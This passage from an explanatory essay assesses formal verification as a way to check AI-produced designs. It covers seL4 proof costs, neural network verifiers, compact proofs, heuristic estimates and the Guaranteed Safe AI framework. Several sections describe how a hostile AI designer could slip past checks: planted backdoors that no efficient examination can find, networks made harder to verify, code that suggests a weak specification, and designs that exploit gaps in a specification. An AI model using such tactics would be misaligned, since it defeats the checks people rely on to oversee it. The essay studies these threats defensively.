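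A careful mathematician in place of *A* would fail the same test if the program looped forever when she predicted within a day that it would stop, and stopped otherwise. A colleague who trusts her never to make a false claim can prove that the program will stop, but she cannot truthfully make that prediction. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows a difference between what a reasoner can answer correctly and what someone else who trusts it can. Either could be a machine, and they do not claim that human reasoning is superior to AI. A second trusted AI could give the right answer about *A*'s program, but someone could then write a new program that defeats the second AI in the same way.

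The result therefore only slightly weakens the case for checking designs. A proof checker should be safe and trusted in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, but it doesn't need to be generally intelligent. It will fail to approve some harmless programs that run a copy of the checker and do the opposite of its verdict, but a factory doesn't need such programs. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference may become less far-fetched once AI systems have general-purpose abilities.

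### Too many states to list

Engineers who write programs to be verified rarely run into these logical limits. The amount of work checking takes is a much more common obstacle, and the first reason for it is the number of states a program can be in.

A component that can only be on or off has two states, and each further component doubles the number of possible states. Three hundred such components, equivalent to less than 38 bytes of memory, have 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would need about 5 × 10^54 times the age of the universe to check them all.

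Engineers call this growth the state explosion. It is a particular problem for model checking, in which a program automatically explores the states a design can reach. Good tools treat many states as one group, so they can check much larger designs than they could by listing every state, but they still fail on large designs. The valve controller avoided this problem because its invariant covered all 2^300 positions at once. Heiser (2019), a computer scientist whose group created the seL4 kernel, notes in his lecture slides *Verification and seL4* that theorem proving can handle even infinitely many states but is "very labour-intensive".

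Chip makers have strong reasons to find errors before manufacture, as Intel's bill for the Pentium division bug shows. By 2000 they routinely used automatic solvers to check their designs, according to Tegmark and Omohundro. They often prove smaller parts correct and test the whole chip by simulation, running the design on large numbers of partly random inputs and checking the results. In 2023 a team reported that it had proved a circuit for double-precision division correct by splitting the problem into pieces, which took seven and a half hours of total running time. Testing all 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of 64-bit inputs at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years.

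Omohundro thinks the seven and a half hours show that the tool relied on search and had little mathematics to draw on. He expects AI to do better by formalising the reasons engineers already have for believing that a whole chip works. A proof also has to be found only once, and the guarantee for one part can be an assumption in the proof for the next.

Combining verified parts takes further work. Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argues, in a keynote described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), that every component can behave exactly as proven while the system remains unpredictable. If a factory installs two heaters in one cupboard, each with a verified limit of 80, the cupboard may receive 160. Both proofs are correct, but somebody still has to state and prove a limit for the cupboard.

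### The labour in the seL4 proof

The seL4 team's first proof, completed in 2009, covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every verified line of code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel. Design, coding and verification took about 25 person-years, including roughly 20 for the proof and about two for the kernel itself. Nearly half of the proof effort went into general tools and libraries, and the team thought it could do the whole project again in less than ten person-years. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof for CompCert, a verified compiler.

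Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before that part of the proof began in earnest, and the proof found another 144. The team put the cost of the effort at $362 per line of code, compared with a common rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at a high security level, which gives less assurance.

The seL4 proof had about 500,000 lines by 2015, and *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports more than a million. Some of the growth comes from proving new security properties and some from supporting new processors, since a proof for one processor does not automatically carry over to another. The team first proved in 2012 that the kernel keeps one application's secrets from another, but the seL4 Foundation did not announce the same result for 64-bit Arm processors until 2026. On those processors, some data can remain in registers when the kernel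 switches between programs, so the engineers had to develop new proof techniques. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, some properties still have no proof on some platforms.

Any change to a verified program may also invalidate some of its proofs. In the seL4 team's early experience, the work needed to update the proofs varied widely from change to change.

| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
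|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | One day | About a week |
| New way of replying to messages | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The new way of replying took so much work to verify because it broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. An ordinary software company might treat a change to 5% of a small program as a routine update. If checking each such update took a person-year, the company would have to choose between falling behind and running unverified code.

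### How far AI has lowered the cost

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to produce a proof of the xv6 kernel, which is a little smaller than seL4, in 102 days. Even if both researchers had worked on it every day, that would be less than one person-year, compared with about 20 for seL4. The comparison is rough, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to AI, because the two proofs establish different things and the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools.

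The xv6 proof is also about nine times longer per line of code. This matters less than it would have when people wrote every line. Heiser (2009) explained in *seL4 kernel is formally verified* that a proof's size reflects the effort behind it, not its trustworthiness. In the same message he called verification "out of the question" for any operating system kernel except a microkernel, a very small type that leaves most services to other programs. xv6 is not a microkernel, but it is as small as one, so its proof does not show that AI can verify something like Linux, which has tens of millions of lines.

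Other researchers have tested AI on the seL4 proof itself. In the best earlier result, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 theorems from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers, and it proved 52% of 660 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proved 77.6% of another set. The sets differ, so these figures give only a rough idea of the rate of progress.

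They also leave out some of the most laborious work. Zhang and colleagues gave their model each theorem along with the relevant definitions and previously proved lemmas, all of which people had worked out over many years. In the original project, the team needed more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the larger of the two main stages. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* likewise reports that the frustration of using Lean often came from an earlier decision that blocked progress and forced the researcher to rewrite several definitions and proofs, and seldom from proving a single theorem.

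AI is beginning to help with this rewriting too. Tweag (2026), a software company, considers maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, since a small change to a data type can affect many proofs. One of its engineers was impressed by how well language models handled changes spread across many places. This is one person's experience, but making maintenance easier might matter more than making the first proof easier, because a program in use keeps changing.

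*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest estimate of the saving. AI agents wrote and verified a range of security software, including encryption and secure messaging, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The prover showed that selected parts of the code computed the right result, but for most of the software it showed only that certain kinds of error, such as reading outside an array, would not occur. It could not detect some defects, which Philipp resolved using test cases with known answers, trials with other software and human review.

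## Checking designs that are neural networks

The blueprint of a present-day AI system is mostly a long list of learned numbers, called parameters. The system is a network of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of the parameters, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Anyone who has the list can read every number and calculate exactly what the network will output for any given input.

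The small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. Reading them at one per second would take almost four years and reveal very little about what the model does. In the heater program, the cap of 80 is on one line, whereas in a trained network a single behaviour usually depends on many parameters, and each parameter affects many behaviours. The units are not much easier to interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) explains that one unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

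### Proving a bound on a tiny network

A network is still an exact mathematical object, so people can prove things about it. Take one with a single input *x*, two units, and the output

*y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*).

The specification is that *y* is at most 1.5 for every *x* from −1 to 1.

The simplest method works out a range for each unit and combines the ranges. If *x* is between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) is between 0 and 1, and so is relu(−*x*). Their sum, *y*, is therefore between 0 and 2. That range is correct but too wide to prove the specification. The true range is 0 to 1, because *y* is *x* without its sign. The method loses accuracy because it treats the units separately. One unit reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and the other only at *x* = −1, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

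Splitting the range at *x* = 0 solves the problem.

- If *x* is from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* is between 0 and 1.
- If *x* is from −1 to 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so *y* is again between 0 and 1.

These cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1.5.

A better kind of bound can sometimes avoid the split. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the zonotope, a well-established bound that records what different units have in common. Over this range, relu(*x*) is within 1/4 of *x*/2 + 1/4, and relu(−*x*) is within 1/4 of −*x*/2 + 1/4. When we add these, the *x* terms cancel, so *y* must be between 0 and 1, which is exactly its true range.

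Every unit that might be on or off adds some slack to such a bound, and over many layers the slack can grow until the bound proves nothing useful. The leading verifiers therefore combine both ideas by calculating bounds, splitting the cases where the bounds are too loose, and repeating. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, call a method complete if it can settle every question with a proof or a counterexample, though perhaps very slowly. Incomplete methods handle larger networks but sometimes raise a false alarm about a property that holds. A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove would therefore reject some designs that have the required property.

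### Why the splits multiply

Each time a verifier has to split on whether a unit is on or off, the number of cases can double, so *n* such units can produce 2^*n* cases. Only two of the tiny network's four on/off combinations can occur, because both units switch at *x* = 0. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each. That allows up to 2^300 combinations, as many as for the 300 valves. A good verifier never checks most of them individually, because one bound can settle a large group.

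Probably no method can check every neural network quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of relu networks is NP-complete. Anyone with a counterexample can confirm it quickly by running the network. But a method that could always tell quickly whether one exists would also quickly solve a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

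The connection with logic is easy to see. Suppose a puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two expressions turn the puzzle into a network:

- relu(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 if the values break this condition, and 0 if they satisfy it.
- *a* − relu(2*a* − 1) is 0 if *a* is exactly 0 or 1, and positive if *a* is anywhere in between.

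The network's output is the sum of one expression of the first type for each condition and one of the second type for each variable. This sum is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. So proving that the output is always above 0 also proves that the puzzle has no solution.

Networks like this appear in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled all 100 of these networks, which came from puzzles with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

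A neural network may also be harder to check than it needs to be. Another set of problems in the competition was made with a program that rewrites a network so that more of its units could be either on or off, while its outputs stay the same. The winner settled all 120 of these problems, and a deliberately simple tool settled 52. A hostile designer could use the same technique to make a network harder to check. A strict checker that ran out of time on an unsafe network would still reject it.

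### What the best verifiers can prove

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July, with 13 tools. Each problem consisted of a network, a range of inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit, usually under two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are its results on six of the 24 sets:

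| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs covered by each property | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A region around rewordings of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within stated limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
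| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to one picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels of one picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence classifiers are tiny, but they account for almost a third of the problems. Without them, the winner's success rate falls to 91%. A counterexample counts as a success for the verifier, even though it shows that the network violates the property being checked. On the traffic sign networks, the winner proved none of the 45 properties true and showed that 36 were false.

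Most of the properties are local, covering only a small neighbourhood of one example. A typical one requires a classifier to keep the same label for a particular photograph if the brightness of each pixel changes by no more than one step out of 255. A proof covers every combination of such changes but doesn't apply to other photographs. One set of problems models a camera moving in a room by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The 18 proofs about VGGNet-16 are impressive for a network of that size, but they cover a tiny fraction of the pictures it might receive.

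The safety certificates are an exception. These networks check whether a controlled system will stay within safe limits, and the property has to hold in every state within a stated range. This is much closer to what a factory would want for its heater, but the networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, much as Omohundro recommends for ordinary programs, but this usually makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe some of the best classifiers of this kind, which sort small pictures into ten categories. One labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and a verifier can prove that 66% of the pictures will keep the correct label under changes of up to two brightness steps. For changes of up to eight steps, the figures for a network of the same type are 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers label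 well over 95% of these pictures correctly, but with no such guarantee.

A verdict from one of these tools is weaker than a machine-checked proof, because people must trust the whole tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. A tool called Act reported proving all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets of problems. The people who built the transformer problems had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, so a mistaken proof would probably go unnoticed. The results therefore don't show whether Act did better than the winner or made mistakes. The organisers would like every tool to eventually output a proof that another program can check.

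Such a rule would also make it less important who wrote the tool. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, which came a close second and had no recorded errors. Two researchers directed Claude Code's work over two months.

### The distance to a frontier model

Dolcetti and colleagues note that newer language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16. Even at 100 million parameters, verification succeeds only some of the time. *Veriphi* (2026) reports tests on a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga cargo aircraft. On four of ten sampled problems, the verifier could show that the model would cope with 5% changes to the input.

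Language models also have a very large number of possible inputs. GPT-2 reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. There are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model, and not examine its parameters, may have to try every sequence before it can prove a claim about all of them. A verifier that examines the parameters can in principle do better, but only if it finds structure that lets it check many sequences at once.

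Limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes would make a test at one input informative about a wide range of nearby inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this conflicts with what language models have to do, since adding "not" to a sentence can rightly reverse the answer. The limits also become looser from layer to layer, and they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some algorithms need.

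*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to verifying a whole language model. It tests whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change by at most 0.002, which is probably too little to turn one word into another. The method relies on a safety factor. With a factor of 2, it succeeded on 40% of 50 samples, and random tests and deliberate attacks found no wrong certificates for GPT-2 or a smaller model. With a factor of 1.5, the success rate was 54%, but some of the certificates were wrong. The tests are good evidence that a factor of 2 is enough, but they don't prove it. GPT-2 is also seven years old and tiny by current standards.

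Defining the properties to verify can also be difficult, and a larger computer would not solve that problem. Everyone knows the right label for a photograph of a stop sign, but Dolcetti and colleagues observe that the properties are much harder to define when a model generates text or pictures. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid a direct proof about the whole network.

### Turning a network into ordinary code

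One way to check a design that is a neural network is to extract its algorithms as code and run only that code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. They argue that other programs can run these algorithms fast enough, since those programs can also use today's parallel hardware.

For the tiny network, the extracted program would be:

- if *x* ≥ 0, output *x*;
- otherwise, output −*x*.

Each branch is at most 1 over the permitted range, so the proof takes two lines. Nobody has to prove that the program matches the network. If the extraction contains a mistake, the program may perform badly, but it will still meet the specification. This is an advantage over explaining a network while continuing to use it.

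Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested automatic extraction in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small networks on simple algorithmic tasks and tried to convert each network into a Python program. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing code directly, but it failed 13 of the tasks that the extraction method solved.

All of these tasks have short exact solutions, but much of what large networks do may not. Nobody has written a short program that recognises a dog in a photograph, and a faithful translation of a network that does so might contain millions of unexplained numbers, making it as hard to verify as the network. Having an AI write the program directly currently looks more promising, because AI has quickly improved at producing code with proofs, but this works only for tasks that ordinary code can do well.

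### Proofs built on an explanation

If people want to keep the network, an explanation of how it works may shorten the proof. Suppose a network is meant to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs would measure its accuracy exactly. But if the network works by giving the most attention to the largest number and then copying it, a proof can treat these two steps separately and cover many inputs at once.

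Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list, and built 102 proof strategies that relied to different degrees on explanations of how the networks worked. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds on performance. The main difficulty was that the networks only roughly followed the explained algorithm, so a compact proof had to allow for many small deviations, which added up in the worst case.

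These proofs establish with certainty a minimum accuracy over all inputs, but this is only an average-case guarantee. A network that is right on at least 99% of the 16.8 million inputs may still be wrong on 168,000 of them, and a hostile designer could choose which. To be useful against such a designer, a compact proof would have to show that no input produces a particular harmful output.

Later work extended the approach to other small networks, all still far simpler than a language model. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine permutations, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. In the same year, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found a compact way to bound one of the hardest parts of a network that adds numbers on a clock face.

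Ladner and Althoff have begun to apply formal bounds to explanations of real language models. Researchers often explain such a model by training a second, more readable network to imitate one part of it, with each unit meant to respond to a recognisable topic. The explanation is reliable only if the second network matches the part it imitates, so Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the two could differ when somebody rewords the input.

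The differences were substantial throughout GPT-2 and grew in the later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the explanations mean much. Training a stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, of the 20 most active topics for a sentence, only two or three were certain to stay among the most active after rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

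They also had to check one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. They propose combining the results by showing that every possible output of one layer falls within the range already checked for the next. For one layer of GPT-2, the checked range is still about five times too small.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, accepts that proofs about large networks may be infeasible. It is trying to develop heuristic explanations, which give a reasoned but revisable estimate of how a network behaves. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). You assume that two quantities are independent if you know of no connection between them, and you revise the estimate when someone points one out.

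The two units of the tiny network show how this works. If *x* is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the average output of each unit is 1/4. To estimate the average of relu(*x*) × relu(−*x*), we can start by presuming that the units are independent, which gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If somebody then points out that both units depend on *x* and are never positive together, we correct the estimate to 0. A proof from sound rules would never need such a correction. But proving that a million small effects don't combine in some unlucky way may be impossible in practice, while presuming that they don't takes no time.

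For safety, the aim would be to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output even if it is too rare to appear in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested two types of method for estimating how often small transformers would produce particular rare tokens. One searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected the estimate for having favoured those inputs. The other modelled the network's internal activity and extrapolated from it. Both did better than ordinary random sampling. The search was more accurate than the extrapolation, although the extrapolation is closer in spirit to ARC's programme.

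The presumption of independence is reasonable for effects that arose by accident, but a hostile designer can arrange for several harmless-looking effects to coincide on one input. The estimate would then be wrong until somebody noticed the connection. ARC's approach could make inspection much better without giving a worst-case guarantee.

### Removing flaws without finding them

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can plant flaws in a neural network that no efficient examination can find. An efficient checker that never accepted such a flawed network would therefore have to reject nearly all the sound networks that look the same, unless the designer also supplied a proof.

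It is sometimes possible to remove a flaw without finding it. Suppose a network should calculate 3*x* modulo 101, which means the remainder after dividing 3*x* by 101, for whole numbers from 0 to 100. Somebody has tampered with it so that its answer at 73 is wrong. A user who wants the answer for 73 can avoid asking for it directly:

1. Choose a random number from 0 to 100, say 20.
2. Ask the network about 73 + 20 = 93, which gives 77, and about 20, which gives 60.
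3. Subtract to get 77 − 60 = 17, the correct answer for 73.

(If the sum in step 2 is over 100, or the difference in step 3 is negative, the user again takes the remainder modulo 101.) Only two of the 101 possible random numbers would lead to a question about 73 itself. The user can make the chance of an error very small by repeating the steps and taking the most common answer. The user doesn't need to know where the flaw is, or whether there is one. The designer can't prepare for the questions, because the user chooses them at random after the network is finished.

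*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this principle and proves that it can remove or weaken planted flaws when the correct answers come close to following certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The methods only run the network and never examine its parameters, so it makes no difference how well the designer has hidden the flaw. However, the user must know how the correct answers to different questions are related, and the network must be right on most inputs. Nobody knows of such a relationship for tasks like giving medical advice or designing a machine.

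## Whether the specification and the model of the world capture what matters

A controller that always sends the heater 0 would meet the factory's specification, even though the heater would never heat. Zero is at most 80 for every reading, so the proof takes one line, and the proof checker accepts it just as it accepts the proof for min(80, 2*x*).

A second requirement could be that the output must be at least *x* or 80, whichever is smaller. This rules out the idle controller but allows one that outputs 80 for even readings and the minimum for odd ones. If the reading flickers between 50 and 51, the power jumps between 80 and 51, which eventually wears out the heater. A third requirement, that the output may change by at most 2 when the reading changes by 1, rules out this controller too. But a program could still meet all three requirements while copying the factory's production records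 to an outside server.

Such gaps rarely cause problems with an honest designer, who wants the heater to work and fills in what the factory forgot to write down. A hostile designer can look for a harmful design among those the specification allows. A more reliable checker would not prevent this, because a design that meets the written requirement but not the intended one has a valid proof and passes every time.

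The newsletter Computer Things gives a very small example, a function called "inc", short for "increment", that subtracts 1. If the specification requires only that the function turn one whole number into another, the code is provably correct.

*VERINA* (2025), whose programming tasks come with reference specifications, distinguishes two ways for a specification to be wrong. A specification is sound if it admits only correct programs, and complete if it admits all of them. If the heater is dangerous above 80, "at most 100" is unsound and leads to false acceptances, while "at most 60" is sound but incomplete and leads to false rejections. Someone unsure of the limit can choose a low number to be safe, because the danger lies at one end of a scale, but a requirement such as "gives good medical advice" has no obvious cautious direction.

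### Where verified software has failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that remain in software after it has been proved correct. A distributed system runs on several servers, which have to keep their data consistent even when messages are lost or a server crashes. The researchers examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. They spent more than eight months searching specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many errors of that kind, so the proofs had been effective in preventing them.

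Two of the 16 bugs were in specifications. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. A bank that relied on that specification could have a valid proof and still take a customer's payment twice. Three more bugs were in the verification tools.

The other 11 were in what the researchers call the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. These bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the program's surroundings. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which this went wrong:

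1. One user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request".
2. A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" elsewhere.
3. The network delivers the first message again, and the server changes "Request" back to "NA".
4. A third user finds the reply, but the request that prompted it has gone.

The algorithm exists to prevent exactly this, and it would have done so on the network that the proof assumed.

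The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, so testing them takes little effort. A toolkit the researchers built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three research prototypes are a small sample, and they may have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely.

More recent cases follow the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack in April 2026 on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. In 105 million runs on deliberately awkward inputs, the verified code had no memory errors. The tests found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in software that Lean programs rely on to run. The other let an attacker stop the program from working (a denial of service), because nobody had written a specification to rule this out.

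A specification can also contain a simple mistake. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports one in another company's verified cryptographic library. To round a division to the nearest whole number, you add half the divisor before dividing. The divisor here is 2^*d*, so the specification should add 2^(*d* − 1), but it always adds 1,664. If *d* is 4, an input of 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 1,664/16 = 104. If Symbolic Software is right, either the program calculates the wrong answer or nobody had proved that it meets this specification.

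### When AI writes the specification

Bursuc and colleagues tested AI models by giving them a finished formal specification, and adding a plain-language description made little difference. The models could evidently work from the specification alone, so their success is not evidence that the specification matched the description.

The results are weaker when AI has to start from plain language. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) asked models to read a description, write the specification and the code, and prove that the code met the specification. Even o3-mini, a strong model at the time, passed less than 4% of the tests. Many of the outputs did not compile, so the score reflects trouble with the languages the models had to write in as well as with the meaning of the descriptions. Current models would presumably do better.

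Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested more directly whether specifications match their requirements, using newer models, including GPT-5.5. They collected 1,403 short C programs written by people for programming contests, of which 903 gave wrong answers. They gave a model the contest's plain-language requirement and one of the programs, without saying whether the program was right, and had it write a formal specification. An automatic verifier then checked the program against the specification. A wrong program should fail this check if the specification is faithful.

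Some incorrect programs passed because the model wrote a specification that was too weak or that copied the program's error. Suppose the output must not exceed 80, but the program can output 90. A specification that only requires the output to be a number would not expose the error. Neither would a limit of 90, which the model might take from the code. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by having the model work out the requirement before it looked at the code and by having a second AI judge each draft, but the failures still occurred. An existing method that reasons about programs in ordinary language, without formal proof, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

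An untrusted designer could exploit the second kind of error by writing code that suggests a harmless-looking but mistaken specification. The obvious precaution is to finalize the specification before anyone, human or AI, sees the design. Wang and colleagues point out that verifiers also need statements about the inside of the program, such as loop invariants, which nobody can write without the code. But the designer can safely supply these, because the verifier checks them and a false one makes the proof fail. Only the statements about the program's inputs and required outputs have to come from somebody the factory trusts.

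No program can fully check those statements against the factory's intention, because the intention isn't written in a form that a program can compare. A benchmark avoids this problem by using a reference specification that people wrote beforehand, but a factory that had one wouldn't need the AI's version. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) observes that existing methods concentrate on whether the formal text is well formed and give limited help in judging whether it captures what people meant. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) notes that a mistake in a generated specification can change the objective of the code that the model writes next.

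### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The heater's limit of 80 restricts a program's output. People usually care about the effects of that output, such as whether the curtains catch fire, and a proof about those effects needs a description of the room.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a general scheme for such proofs. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not. The guarantee does not depend on how the system was produced or whether anyone understands its internal workings.

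For the heater, suppose the curtains scorch at 200 °C. The world model might be

surface temperature = room temperature + 2 × power,

with the room between 0 and 35 °C. At the maximum power of 80, the surface reaches at most 35 + 160 = 195 °C, so the curtains are safe. Now somebody hangs a coat over the heater, and each unit of power adds 3 degrees instead of 2. The surface can reach 35 + 240 = 275 °C. The theorem is still true of the model, but the room is on fire.

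A more cautious model would allow anything from 2 to 3 degrees per unit. The proof then requires a cap of 54, which gives at most 35 + 162 = 197 °C, and the factory loses about a third of its heating. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution where the surroundings are uncertain. They doubt that anyone could build an accurate, readable model of human behaviour, so they suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring safety for all of them. But the range can't be too wide. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, no self-driving car can be proved safe, because another driver could always swerve into it.

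Dalrymple and colleagues grade approaches to each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned set of causal models, tested against scientists' own | Plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
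| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few manageable properties | Randomised tests of a stated property |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks on the system's inputs |
| 5 | None needed; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembled from parts audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
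| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people only have to understand the short proof checker.

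One system can use different levels for different parts. The cap of 80 on the program's output is at level 5 on the first scale, since it holds whatever the room is like. The claim about the curtains might be at level 3, if an expert on heating has approved the formula. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low one on another, so even a level 10 proof about the curtains is only as reliable as the formula.

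The middle levels of the specification scale involve words such as "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts. An engineer could replace "harm" with something measurable, such as the number of hospital admissions. This measure may track harm well until a powerful system begins to optimise for it. The system could then reduce admissions without reducing harm, for example by persuading sick people to stay at home. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". As with the idle heater, the gap between what is specified and what matters can arise without any hostile intent.

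Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make specifications easier to write. Engineers can write requirements for a whole system when they cannot write them for a part. For example, they can require a car to keep a certain distance from people, even though nobody can define exactly what a camera image of a pedestrian looks like. AI can also search for cases in which two proposed specifications give different verdicts. An engineer looking at such a case might notice that a design outputs 0 when she asked for warmth, and she needn't trust the AI to notice this. However, an untrustworthy AI could leave out the cases that reveal the gap in the specification that it would exploit.

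### Mars landers and the laws of physics

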